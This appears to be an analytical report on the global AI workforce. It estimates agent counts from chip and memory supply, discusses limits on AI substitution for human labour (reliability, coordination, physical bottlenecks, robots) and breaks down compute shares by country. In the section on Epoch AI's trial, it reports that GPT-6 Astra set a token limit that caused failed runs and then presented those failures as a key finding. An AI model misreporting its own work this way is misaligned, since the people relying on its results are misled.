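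Companies will also use many of the chips for other things. If they used only 44 per cent for inference, OpenAI's share, the estimate would fall from 33 to 171 million agents to between 15 and 75 million. Memory shipped late in 2027 will not be in use by the start of 2028, because companies will still have to build the data centres and connect the power. Li and Bye's range is best read as the number of agents the hardware could run if its owners used all of it for that purpose.

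### How fast the number grows

Published growth rates for AI chips measure different things. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The capacity of all existing AI chips has grown faster, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Total memory bandwidth shipped, the combined speed at which newly sold chips can read their memory, has grown faster still, at 4.0 to 4.5 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

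The most relevant measure for an AI workforce is how many agents the chips can serve, which grew 4.6-fold in a year. Li calculated this in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by comparing all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. The comparison uses the same workload for both stocks. Each agent has 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000 with each request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

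Capacity for agents grew faster than computing capacity mainly because of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB200 and GB300. According to the iXBT article, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50 per cent of its peak arithmetic. Epoch AI's model rates one GB300 at eight times an H200, far below the factor of 41 in Nvidia's own results. Even Epoch AI's figure may be too high, because when the researchers ran an actual model, Kimi K3, on a GB300, the chip delivered about half of what they had calculated.

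The 4.6-fold rate will probably not last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year before, and when additions grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth has to slow too. The next improvement in Nvidia's range also looks smaller, since Epoch AI expects the VR200 to serve only about 2.2 times as many agents as the GB300. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI projected growth of 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size. That would still multiply the number of agents by about 39 in three years, if memory manufacturers can keep up. Micron, one of the largest, expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

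Better software adds to the gains from better chips. The thirteenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance reflects both, along with competition between suppliers, so multiplying it by the growth in chips would count the better hardware twice. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 when done by a software engineer and $1 to $10 when done by GPT-5. If the AI price fell thirteenfold in a year, the same job would then cost between 8 and 77 cents.

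Few customers use the whole gain to run more agents on the same model. They tend to switch to better models as these come out, and a better model often needs more compute for each task. It may have more weights to read, or it may generate more reasoning tokens before it acts, which also lengthens the record held in memory. If capacity grows 4.6-fold in a year but the new leading model needs three times as much of it per agent, the number of agents grows only by about half, although each is more capable. The same trade-off applies between models available at the same time, and it explains the gap between 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 33 to 171 million on the leading models. A state with a fixed stock of chips can have a large workforce of agents that each use little compute, or a more skilled workforce that is 11 to 58 times smaller.

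Forecasters have made different assumptions about this trade-off. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times as many parameters and so need ten times as much compute per token, while the available compute grew faster still. Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms would keep the leading model's compute per token roughly flat. After two generations, the same chips could run a hundred times as many workers under Aschenbrenner's assumption as under Davidson's.

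These figures all describe supply, and Epoch AI's publications differ on whether there will be enough work to use it. In May 2026 it estimated that demand was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. It concluded that a shortage was likely, especially for agents with long records. In October Li and Bye also worried about a glut. If only a fifth of the new compute earned money at today's prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year.

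Token totals, on which the case for a shortage relies heavily, have become a poor measure of demand for work. Tom's Hardware reports that on OpenRouter, stored text that agents reread accounts for nearly all of the relative growth in token use. The case for a glut relies on today's prices, but if prices keep falling at the recent rate, the same work would sell for about 4% of today's price by the end of 2027. AI companies would then have to sell far more of it, or much better work, to earn those trillions.

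## How far AI workers can stand in for human ones

Li and Bye's figure of 140 to 700 million full-time employees is a count of hours. An hour of an agent's time replaces an hour of a person's only if the agent can do the person's work. The argument's first premise is that agents can do this for most cognitive work. Agents could fall short in four ways. Some tasks may be beyond them, and they may do others too unreliably. A large number of agents may be unable to divide a job among themselves and combine the results. And most work needs something besides thought, such as a laboratory, a customer's approval or physical labour.

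### Which tasks AI can do

High scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are weak evidence of how well AI can do a job, because test designers prefer tasks they can grade easily and companies sometimes train models with the tests in mind. Epoch AI therefore tried using AI to do its own staff's work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI a set of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October of five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to people.

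Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI scored highest in Epoch AI's trial, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI could hand over a task only to a model that met all of them, and it would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. But it could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so the researchers dropped that task from the trial and partly automated it in their daily work.

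Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard for employees either. The six included the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. These results are good evidence about a small research organisation, where much of the work is open-ended. They are weaker evidence about insurance claims or bookkeeping, since the October models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

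The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, using freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do in fields such as architecture, video, audio and web design. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared, and Fable 5 later automated 15.8 per cent. Part of the gain may come from better software around the model, which the testers improved at the same time, but a sixfold rise is still substantial. The professionals did better on the other 84 per cent of projects.

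The share of whole projects that a model completes can rise quickly as it improves on individual requirements. Suppose a project has 30 requirements, and a model meets each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 30 on only about 4 per cent of projects. If it improves to 98 per cent on each requirement, it will complete about 55 per cent of projects. Hong and colleagues expect something similar at work, with people handing over one task after another as models reach the full standard. A low automation rate today is therefore weak evidence that the rate will still be low in two years.

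In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. The share of work that has moved to AI could be much smaller than that.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, judged in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 was almost AGI, with gaps in many areas. He counted a model as AGI if it could match most experts in most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer. But he pointed out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

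### How often the work is right

METR tests how reliably AI models complete tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month. The January table implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

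In May METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on self-contained tasks that take a skilled person that long, so such an agent cannot necessarily work unsupervised in an office for two days. METR also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. Few of the tasks are that long, so when a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the point where its success rate falls to half lies beyond most of the data, and one or two hard tasks can change the estimate a lot.

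In most firms, the context needed for office work is spread over emails, meetings and people's memories. By contrast, when METR tested an agent on open-source software projects, it was confident that the agent had all the context it needed, because everyone on those projects communicates in public (*Research Update*, 2025). The company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark, AA-Briefcase, from office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that they could find only by combining several sources.

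Such errors take up human time because someone has to look for them. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and checking an agent's version takes two. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person redoes the failures, the job takes six hours of human time on average, a saving of a quarter. At 90 per cent success it takes 2.8 hours. But if the errors are so hard to find that checking takes four hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves nothing.

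A large AI workforce can make up for some unreliability by trying the same job many times. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language or a program that has to pass a test. With a market forecast or a diplomatic brief, a person has to read and judge each attempt. The number of AI workers a country can use therefore depends partly on how many people it has who can judge their work.

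### Dividing work among millions of agents

A country that doubles its workers, factories and land can double its output by doing everything twice. Research is different, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if somebody can split the research into different useful tasks, have people or agents work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

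Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including 10 days of steps that must be done in order. Ten agents could finish it in 19 days and a thousand in just over 10, but a million would save only about two more hours. Faster agents would shorten the thinking in those 10 days, but not physical delays such as waiting for concrete to set.

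Most economic models of automated research assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Trammell adds a limit set by what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods for dividing and coordinating research. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits progress. If the technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold and progress keeps accelerating. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress also accelerates, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation raises the rate of progress once and the acceleration stops.

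Trammell accepts that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and agents can share code and records without years of training. He expects this to greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, though not without limit. But AI agents also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually train agents to differ from one another more than people do, but today's agents differ much less.

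One experiment suggests that the number of AI agents that can usefully work together may already be fairly high for some work. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. If a thousand agents worked the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours, or about 92 years of full-time work for one person. But programmers have written many operating systems, so the parts were already known and the agents could test each one. The result also doesn't show how much the thousandth agent contributed, because Anthropic reported no comparison with a hundred agents. Trammell proposes making such a comparison by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when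 the extra agents begin to repeat each other's work.

His argument shows that this ceiling could matter, but nobody has yet measured well how high it is. It applies mainly to research, since a million agents that each answer a different customer's letter hardly need to coordinate.

### What happens when only part of the work gets cheaper

Software provides the best evidence of how far AI labour leads to finished products, because developers adopted AI early and leave records of every stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of tools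 that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages, where people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Users may not have time for more apps, or the extra apps may be poor; the data fit either explanation.

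Developers were not randomly assigned to use the tools, so they may have adopted them just when they were about to do more work. The researchers tried to account for this by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and running the same analysis on tools without AI. Counting releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more. The study leaves out software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

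Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to physical work, and firms respond by using about 5 per cent more thinking for each unit of physical work, the elasticity is about 0.5. The elasticity is zero for inputs like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones, and infinite for perfect substitutes, such as two brands of the same flour.

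Consider a firm that designs and fits kitchens. Design is cognitive work and fitting is physical, and the two have equal weight in its output. AI agents then multiply the design work by ten while the number of fitters stays the same. The standard formula is

output = (½ × C^r + ½ × P^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

C is cognitive input and P is physical input, and both start at 1. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × P.

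| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive input | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, better plans save the fitters some time, but more planning can at most double the number of kitchens. This limit also depends on the weights. If fitting had a weight of only a fifth, output could rise up to fivefold.

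The same arithmetic applies to rival states. Suppose two otherwise equal countries multiply their cognitive input, one by 100 and the other by 10. With perfect substitutes, the first produces about nine times as much as the second. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it produces only 9 per cent more, and a few extra factories could matter more than a tenfold lead in AI workers.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage of software development and human effort at the next. That number can't be applied to a whole economy or treated as permanent, because it describes how developers worked between 2022 and 2026, when people still reviewed most of the code. If firms come to trust AI reviewers, human review will no longer be a bottleneck, and output could rise sharply without more chips. Bottlenecks in physical work are harder to remove,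 because better software alone cannot install a kitchen or run a blood test.

### How quickly robots could do the physical work

AI agents could do physical work if they had enough robots to control. The software is improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. But physical tasks are harder in a real kitchen than in a simulation, and at the start of 2026 most humanoid robots could do so little useful work that buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing.

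Even if robots could do most manual jobs, manufacturers would still have to build enough of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that they made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Production of humanoids was doubling every six months, but from such a small base that the rate is a poor guide to future production. Sudden demand has sped up production before. American output of fighter aircraft grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. But the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government spending.

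Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories would also take at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant could be ready to make robots in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one type of these gears. The world makes about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. Robots with dexterous hands would need many more reducers of various types.

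Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers, which are far easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas. If those ten million robots worked around the clock without stopping to charge, they would supply as many hours as 42 million full-time workers. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would add to that workforce slowly, while the number of AI agents might grow several-fold a year.

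These estimates assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion. AI engineers could redesign the parts, and capable robots, once there were enough of them, could speed up construction of the next factories. Even then, a country with a large AI workforce would not necessarily get the robots first. China builds factories fastest, and its reducer suppliers, robot makers and customers work close together, so they can improve their designs quickly. If physical work is the bottleneck, that advantage could offset part of an American lead in chips.

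### Work that people cannot do

Counting AI workers as people can also understate their usefulness, because agents may do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business, it proposed a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Few entrepreneurs would hire staff to do that for an untested idea. The agent replaced no one, so its work would not show up in a study of lost jobs.

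A more capable model may also solve problems that no number of ordinary workers could. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely on its own. Anthropic also says that a related model, Mythos 5.2, found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that carry some gene therapies into cells, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. Anthropic is describing its own products, and companies naturally publicise their successes. But if even some of these claims are true, a country with the best model could make discoveries that a rival with ten times as many weaker agents would miss.

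Trammell also argues that AI researchers could improve their judgement of which experiments to try much faster than people can, which would speed up progress even if their number stayed the same. The ceiling on how many agents can usefully work together would then matter less. Biologists would still have to make the capsids and test them in patients, however good the designs were.

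## Where the computing capacity is and who owns it

The argument's third premise is that compute stays concentrated in a few states. Most of it is now American by any sensible count. How far behind China is remains less clear, because estimates of its share range from 5% to almost 20%, partly because they use different definitions of a Chinese chip.

### Four meanings of a country's compute

A country's compute can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own, the chips its companies and citizens use, or the chips its laws can reach. If Microsoft owns a data centre in Texas and rents it to an American hospital, the chips count as US compute under all four meanings. When the business crosses borders, the chips can count towards different countries under different meanings, for example if an American cloud company builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi, fills it with chips from a Taiwanese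 factory and rents the whole building to an Indian bank.

The chips are in the United Arab Emirates, whose government could cut off the electricity or send in the police. An American company owns them, collects the rent and can refuse to renew the lease. The agents work for the Indian bank, so India gets much of the benefit. The laws of several countries apply at once. Emirati courts have authority over the building, American officials can set conditions on shipping the chips there, and Indian regulators can forbid the bank to send its data abroad. Taiwan could have stopped the chips from leaving the factory but has almost no control over them once they are installed. Nobody could have filled the building without Taiwan, but it gets no credit when capacity is counted by location, ownership or use.

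| Chips that count | Country credited in the Abu Dhabi case | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| On its soil | United Arab Emirates | United States 72%, China about 10% (chips sold since 2022) |
| Owned by its companies | United States | Five American companies 71%, all Chinese companies just over 5% (end of 2025) |
| Used by its companies and citizens | India | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI 20–30% (end of 2025); no Chinese figure |
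| Within reach of its laws | Several at once | No published count; American companies designed about 97% |

The best way to define a country's computing capacity depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know who gains from AI in an ordinary year should look at who uses the capacity. A government preparing for a war or an embargo should look at where the data centres are and which states have legal power over them, because an Indian bank that leases capacity in the UAE can't use it if Emirati officials switch off the power.

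### Chips by location

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. The paper combines customs records with data on domestic production, which is sensible because most countries make no AI chips and have to import any they use.

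Customs officials record goods under standard codes, none of which is specific to AI chips. The code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells, shows far fewer American imports than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. The Federal Reserve (2026) says this may be because many GPUs arrive inside graphics cards or servers. Broader codes cover those products but can also include ordinary goods such as laptops. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, found the same problem with chips of all kinds, as recorded imports and domestic production together explained only about half of the chips Americans used.

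Two customs services can classify the same cargo differently. In July 2025 American officials recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the code that covers most servers, while Taiwanese officials recorded $3.9 billion of exports under it. Across three AI-related codes, the two countries' totals were within 3 per cent of each other, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*. Customs records are therefore better evidence of how much equipment a country received than of how many AI chips that equipment contained.

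Another method is to list the world's large groups of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and put about 75 per cent of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Federal Reserve's figures, which draw on Epoch AI's list up to July 2025, work out at 69 per cent for the United States, 18 per cent for China, 4 per cent for the European Union and 10 per cent for everyone else. The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese total as a minimum. Because the sample is so small, a few large projects can change a country's share a lot, and China's recorded total doubled in March 2024.

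The customs method and the list have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement on the American share is reassuring. The American lead over China is about seven to one by AI compute but only 1.6 to 1 by number of servers. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), from a Japanese bank, puts the number of installed servers at 33.4 million in the United States and 21.2 million in China. Most servers run websites, databases and other ordinary software, and few could run a leading AI model at a useful speed.

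### Chips by owner

Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

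Hyperscalers rarely publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimated their purchases from the sellers' revenue. Nvidia has said several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. The researchers divided this among the companies using analysts' estimates, then compared the results with each company's total investment. Analysts had given Meta 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that the proportion of Meta's investment going to Nvidia fell during an AI boom, so the researchers raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. They credited Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves, and Chinese customers with everything Huawei makes.

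The split between hyperscalers is therefore partly a matter of judgement, but the evidence for their combined share is stronger. For CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, the researchers could use its published power capacity. They calculated that its fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and its actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

The 71 per cent owned by hyperscalers and the 72 per cent located in the United States are similar only by coincidence. The ownership figure includes American hyperscalers' data centres abroad and leaves out other American owners. Adding only CoreWeave and xAI (now part of SpaceX) raises the American-owned share to about 78 per cent. Foreign buyers are also significant. Nvidia got 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects to strengthen other countries' own AI capacity, mainly in Canada,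 France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain.

### Chips by user

Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of those they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
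|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts, and the researchers converted this into a number of chips using the power each type needs. They got a similar number from OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing. The Anthropic estimate needs more caution because part of the evidence for it is an internal OpenAI memo about its rival.

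OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million by then, but not all were installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The three companies therefore used between 22 and 30 per cent of the running capacity. Including the laboratories inside Google and Meta raises the share to between 38 and 51 per cent.

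Much of the remaining compute is used for tasks other than running AI workers. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. It could run agents on those chips instead, but it would lose advertising income. Counting every American AI chip as a potential worker therefore overstates the country's current AI workforce, though it may be a fair guide to what the country could assemble in an emergency.

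These estimates also cover only which developers use the compute, not which customers they serve. OpenAI serves around a billion people, nearly three times the population of the United States, so most of its users must live elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI compute by users' nationality. The estimates also exclude Chinese developers, because Epoch AI (2026) began with the American companies it knew best.

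### Chips within reach of the law

No one has counted the chips subject to each country's laws, but ownership data allow a rough estimate for the United States. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 400,000 were official purchases from Nvidia. Even if Huawei designed all the rest, American companies designed about 97 per cent of the world total. American export law covers the advanced chips among these even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, so the share of the world's computing capacity subject to American law is far higher than the 72 per cent located in the United States.

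The US government has the most control over exported chips before they are sold. Once a chip has arrived, it depends on cooperation from the buyer or the host government, or on the threat of withholding the next shipment. It has also mostly chosen not to control remote use. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that a company can use chips in Malaysia without ever having them in its own country. Epoch AI reports that American rules still generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, with some restrictions based on who the customers are and what they do.

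How far the law reaches also depends on who is in government. The January 2025 rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. CSIS, another Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule would harm countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, and might lead them to build on Chinese technology. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months after it was published.

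### Why the Chinese figures differ

China's share is just over 5 per cent by ownership, about 10 per cent by location and 15 to 18 per cent in the lists of large clusters. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the gap between ownership and location. The ownership figure excludes them, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent. Import data can include some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs officials may record a server on arrival whatever the exporter declared. The ownership and location figures also cover different periods.

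None of these estimates includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is an Oracle customer, for example. Any chips it rents from Oracle outside China are used by a Chinese company but owned by an American one. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, argues that American export controls have encouraged Chinese firms to turn to other countries' compute markets. China's share of computing capacity may therefore be larger when measured by use than by location, but no published figure shows by how much.

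All of these percentages could instead overstate China's relative capacity if Huawei's chips run further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated speed, and by that measure Huawei now supplies more of China's compute than Nvidia does.

### The AI workforce divided by country

The location shares can be applied to the earlier estimate of 33 to 171 million agents on the most advanced models.

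| | Share of compute by location | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 24–123 million |
| China | about 10% | 3–17 million |
| All other countries | about 18% | 6–31 million |

On these figures, the United States would have about seven times as many agents as China and, because its population is much smaller, about thirty times as many per resident. The total is so uncertain that the low estimate for the United States is only slightly above the high estimate for China.

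This illustrates scale and is not a forecast. The shares cover chips that reached each country from 2022 onwards, but the range of agents is based on memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. If China's share of new chips falls, it will have fewer agents than shown here. The shares also measure arithmetic speed, although memory usually determines how many agents a chip can serve. Many of the agents in American data centres would work for foreign customers.

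The choice of model could change the comparison even more. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a tenth of that is 190 million. If Chinese operators used DeepSeek while American ones used the most advanced models, China would therefore have more agents than the United States. Each would be less capable, and the estimate assumes Nvidia's newest chips, whereas much of China's compute comes from Huawei. Even so, a sevenfold lead in chips does not necessarily mean a sevenfold lead in agents. The American lead in making models is also smaller, with 104 notable language models in 2025 to China's 62, according to MUFG's count using Epoch AI's data.

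### What decides where new capacity goes

China has an advantage in electricity supply. It generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, against roughly 4,400 in the United States, and its output grew by about 600 terawatt-hours that year. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. A data centre draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it, so running all of them might take 20 gigawatts, or 175 terawatt-hours over a year at full power. That is 4 per cent of American generation, under 2 per cent of Chinese generation, and less than a third of the growth in Chinese generation in 2024.

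China has cheap electricity but only a small share of the chips, because it cannot buy or make enough of them. Huawei built an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a region with plenty of coal and wind power, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee. Cheap electricity would help China much more if it had many more chips.

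The United States as a whole has enough power, at least for now, but data centres need it in one place and within a year or two, and new power lines and large generators can take much longer. In crowded areas such as northern Virginia, developers may wait several years for a grid connection. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that only a small share of its chips are waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were running and the rest were waiting for power. The share is small because a company that buys chips too early pays for expensive machines that earn nothing. Power shortages are therefore more likely to postpone orders than to leave large numbers of chips idle.

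Demand could also outgrow the national supply. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the company would need about 105 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.4 per cent of American electricity generation in 2024.

Local opposition can stop a project that already has funding and a power supply. American residents object to noise, water use and possible increases in electricity bills, and a county council can refuse a permit even when the federal government considers the project important to competition with China. Chinese residents have fewer ways to block a project that officials want. But American developers can often move to another county or state, so opposition may affect where in the country a data centre is built more than whether it is built.

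Memory supply limits the world's total computing capacity but not where it is located, since a chip can go wherever the buyer wants it. When memory factories are full, more chips for one country mean fewer for another. American officials therefore made it a condition of selling Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to China that the sales not reduce supply to American customers. The think tank IFP points out that Chinese buyers could reduce this supply either by taking finished chips that Americans would have bought or by placing orders that occupy factory capacity that could have made chips for Americans. A memory shortage is harder on Chinese manufacturers because they have little access to foreign high-bandwidth memory.

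The United States also depends on foreign factories for its lead. It has most of the world's compute but could not replace it by itself. Asia supplied 65 per cent of the world's AI-related exports in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that by January 2026 American imports of such goods were 111 per cent above their 2023 average.

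Capital may be the largest American advantage. Stewart reports that hyperscalers' investment has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of American GDP. Chinese companies have much less AI income to invest, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

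Even American companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending this fast, because it already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading developers use most of that supply, they could keep up this pace only if total investment more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute will grow more slowly, and states with less capital may find it easier to keep up.

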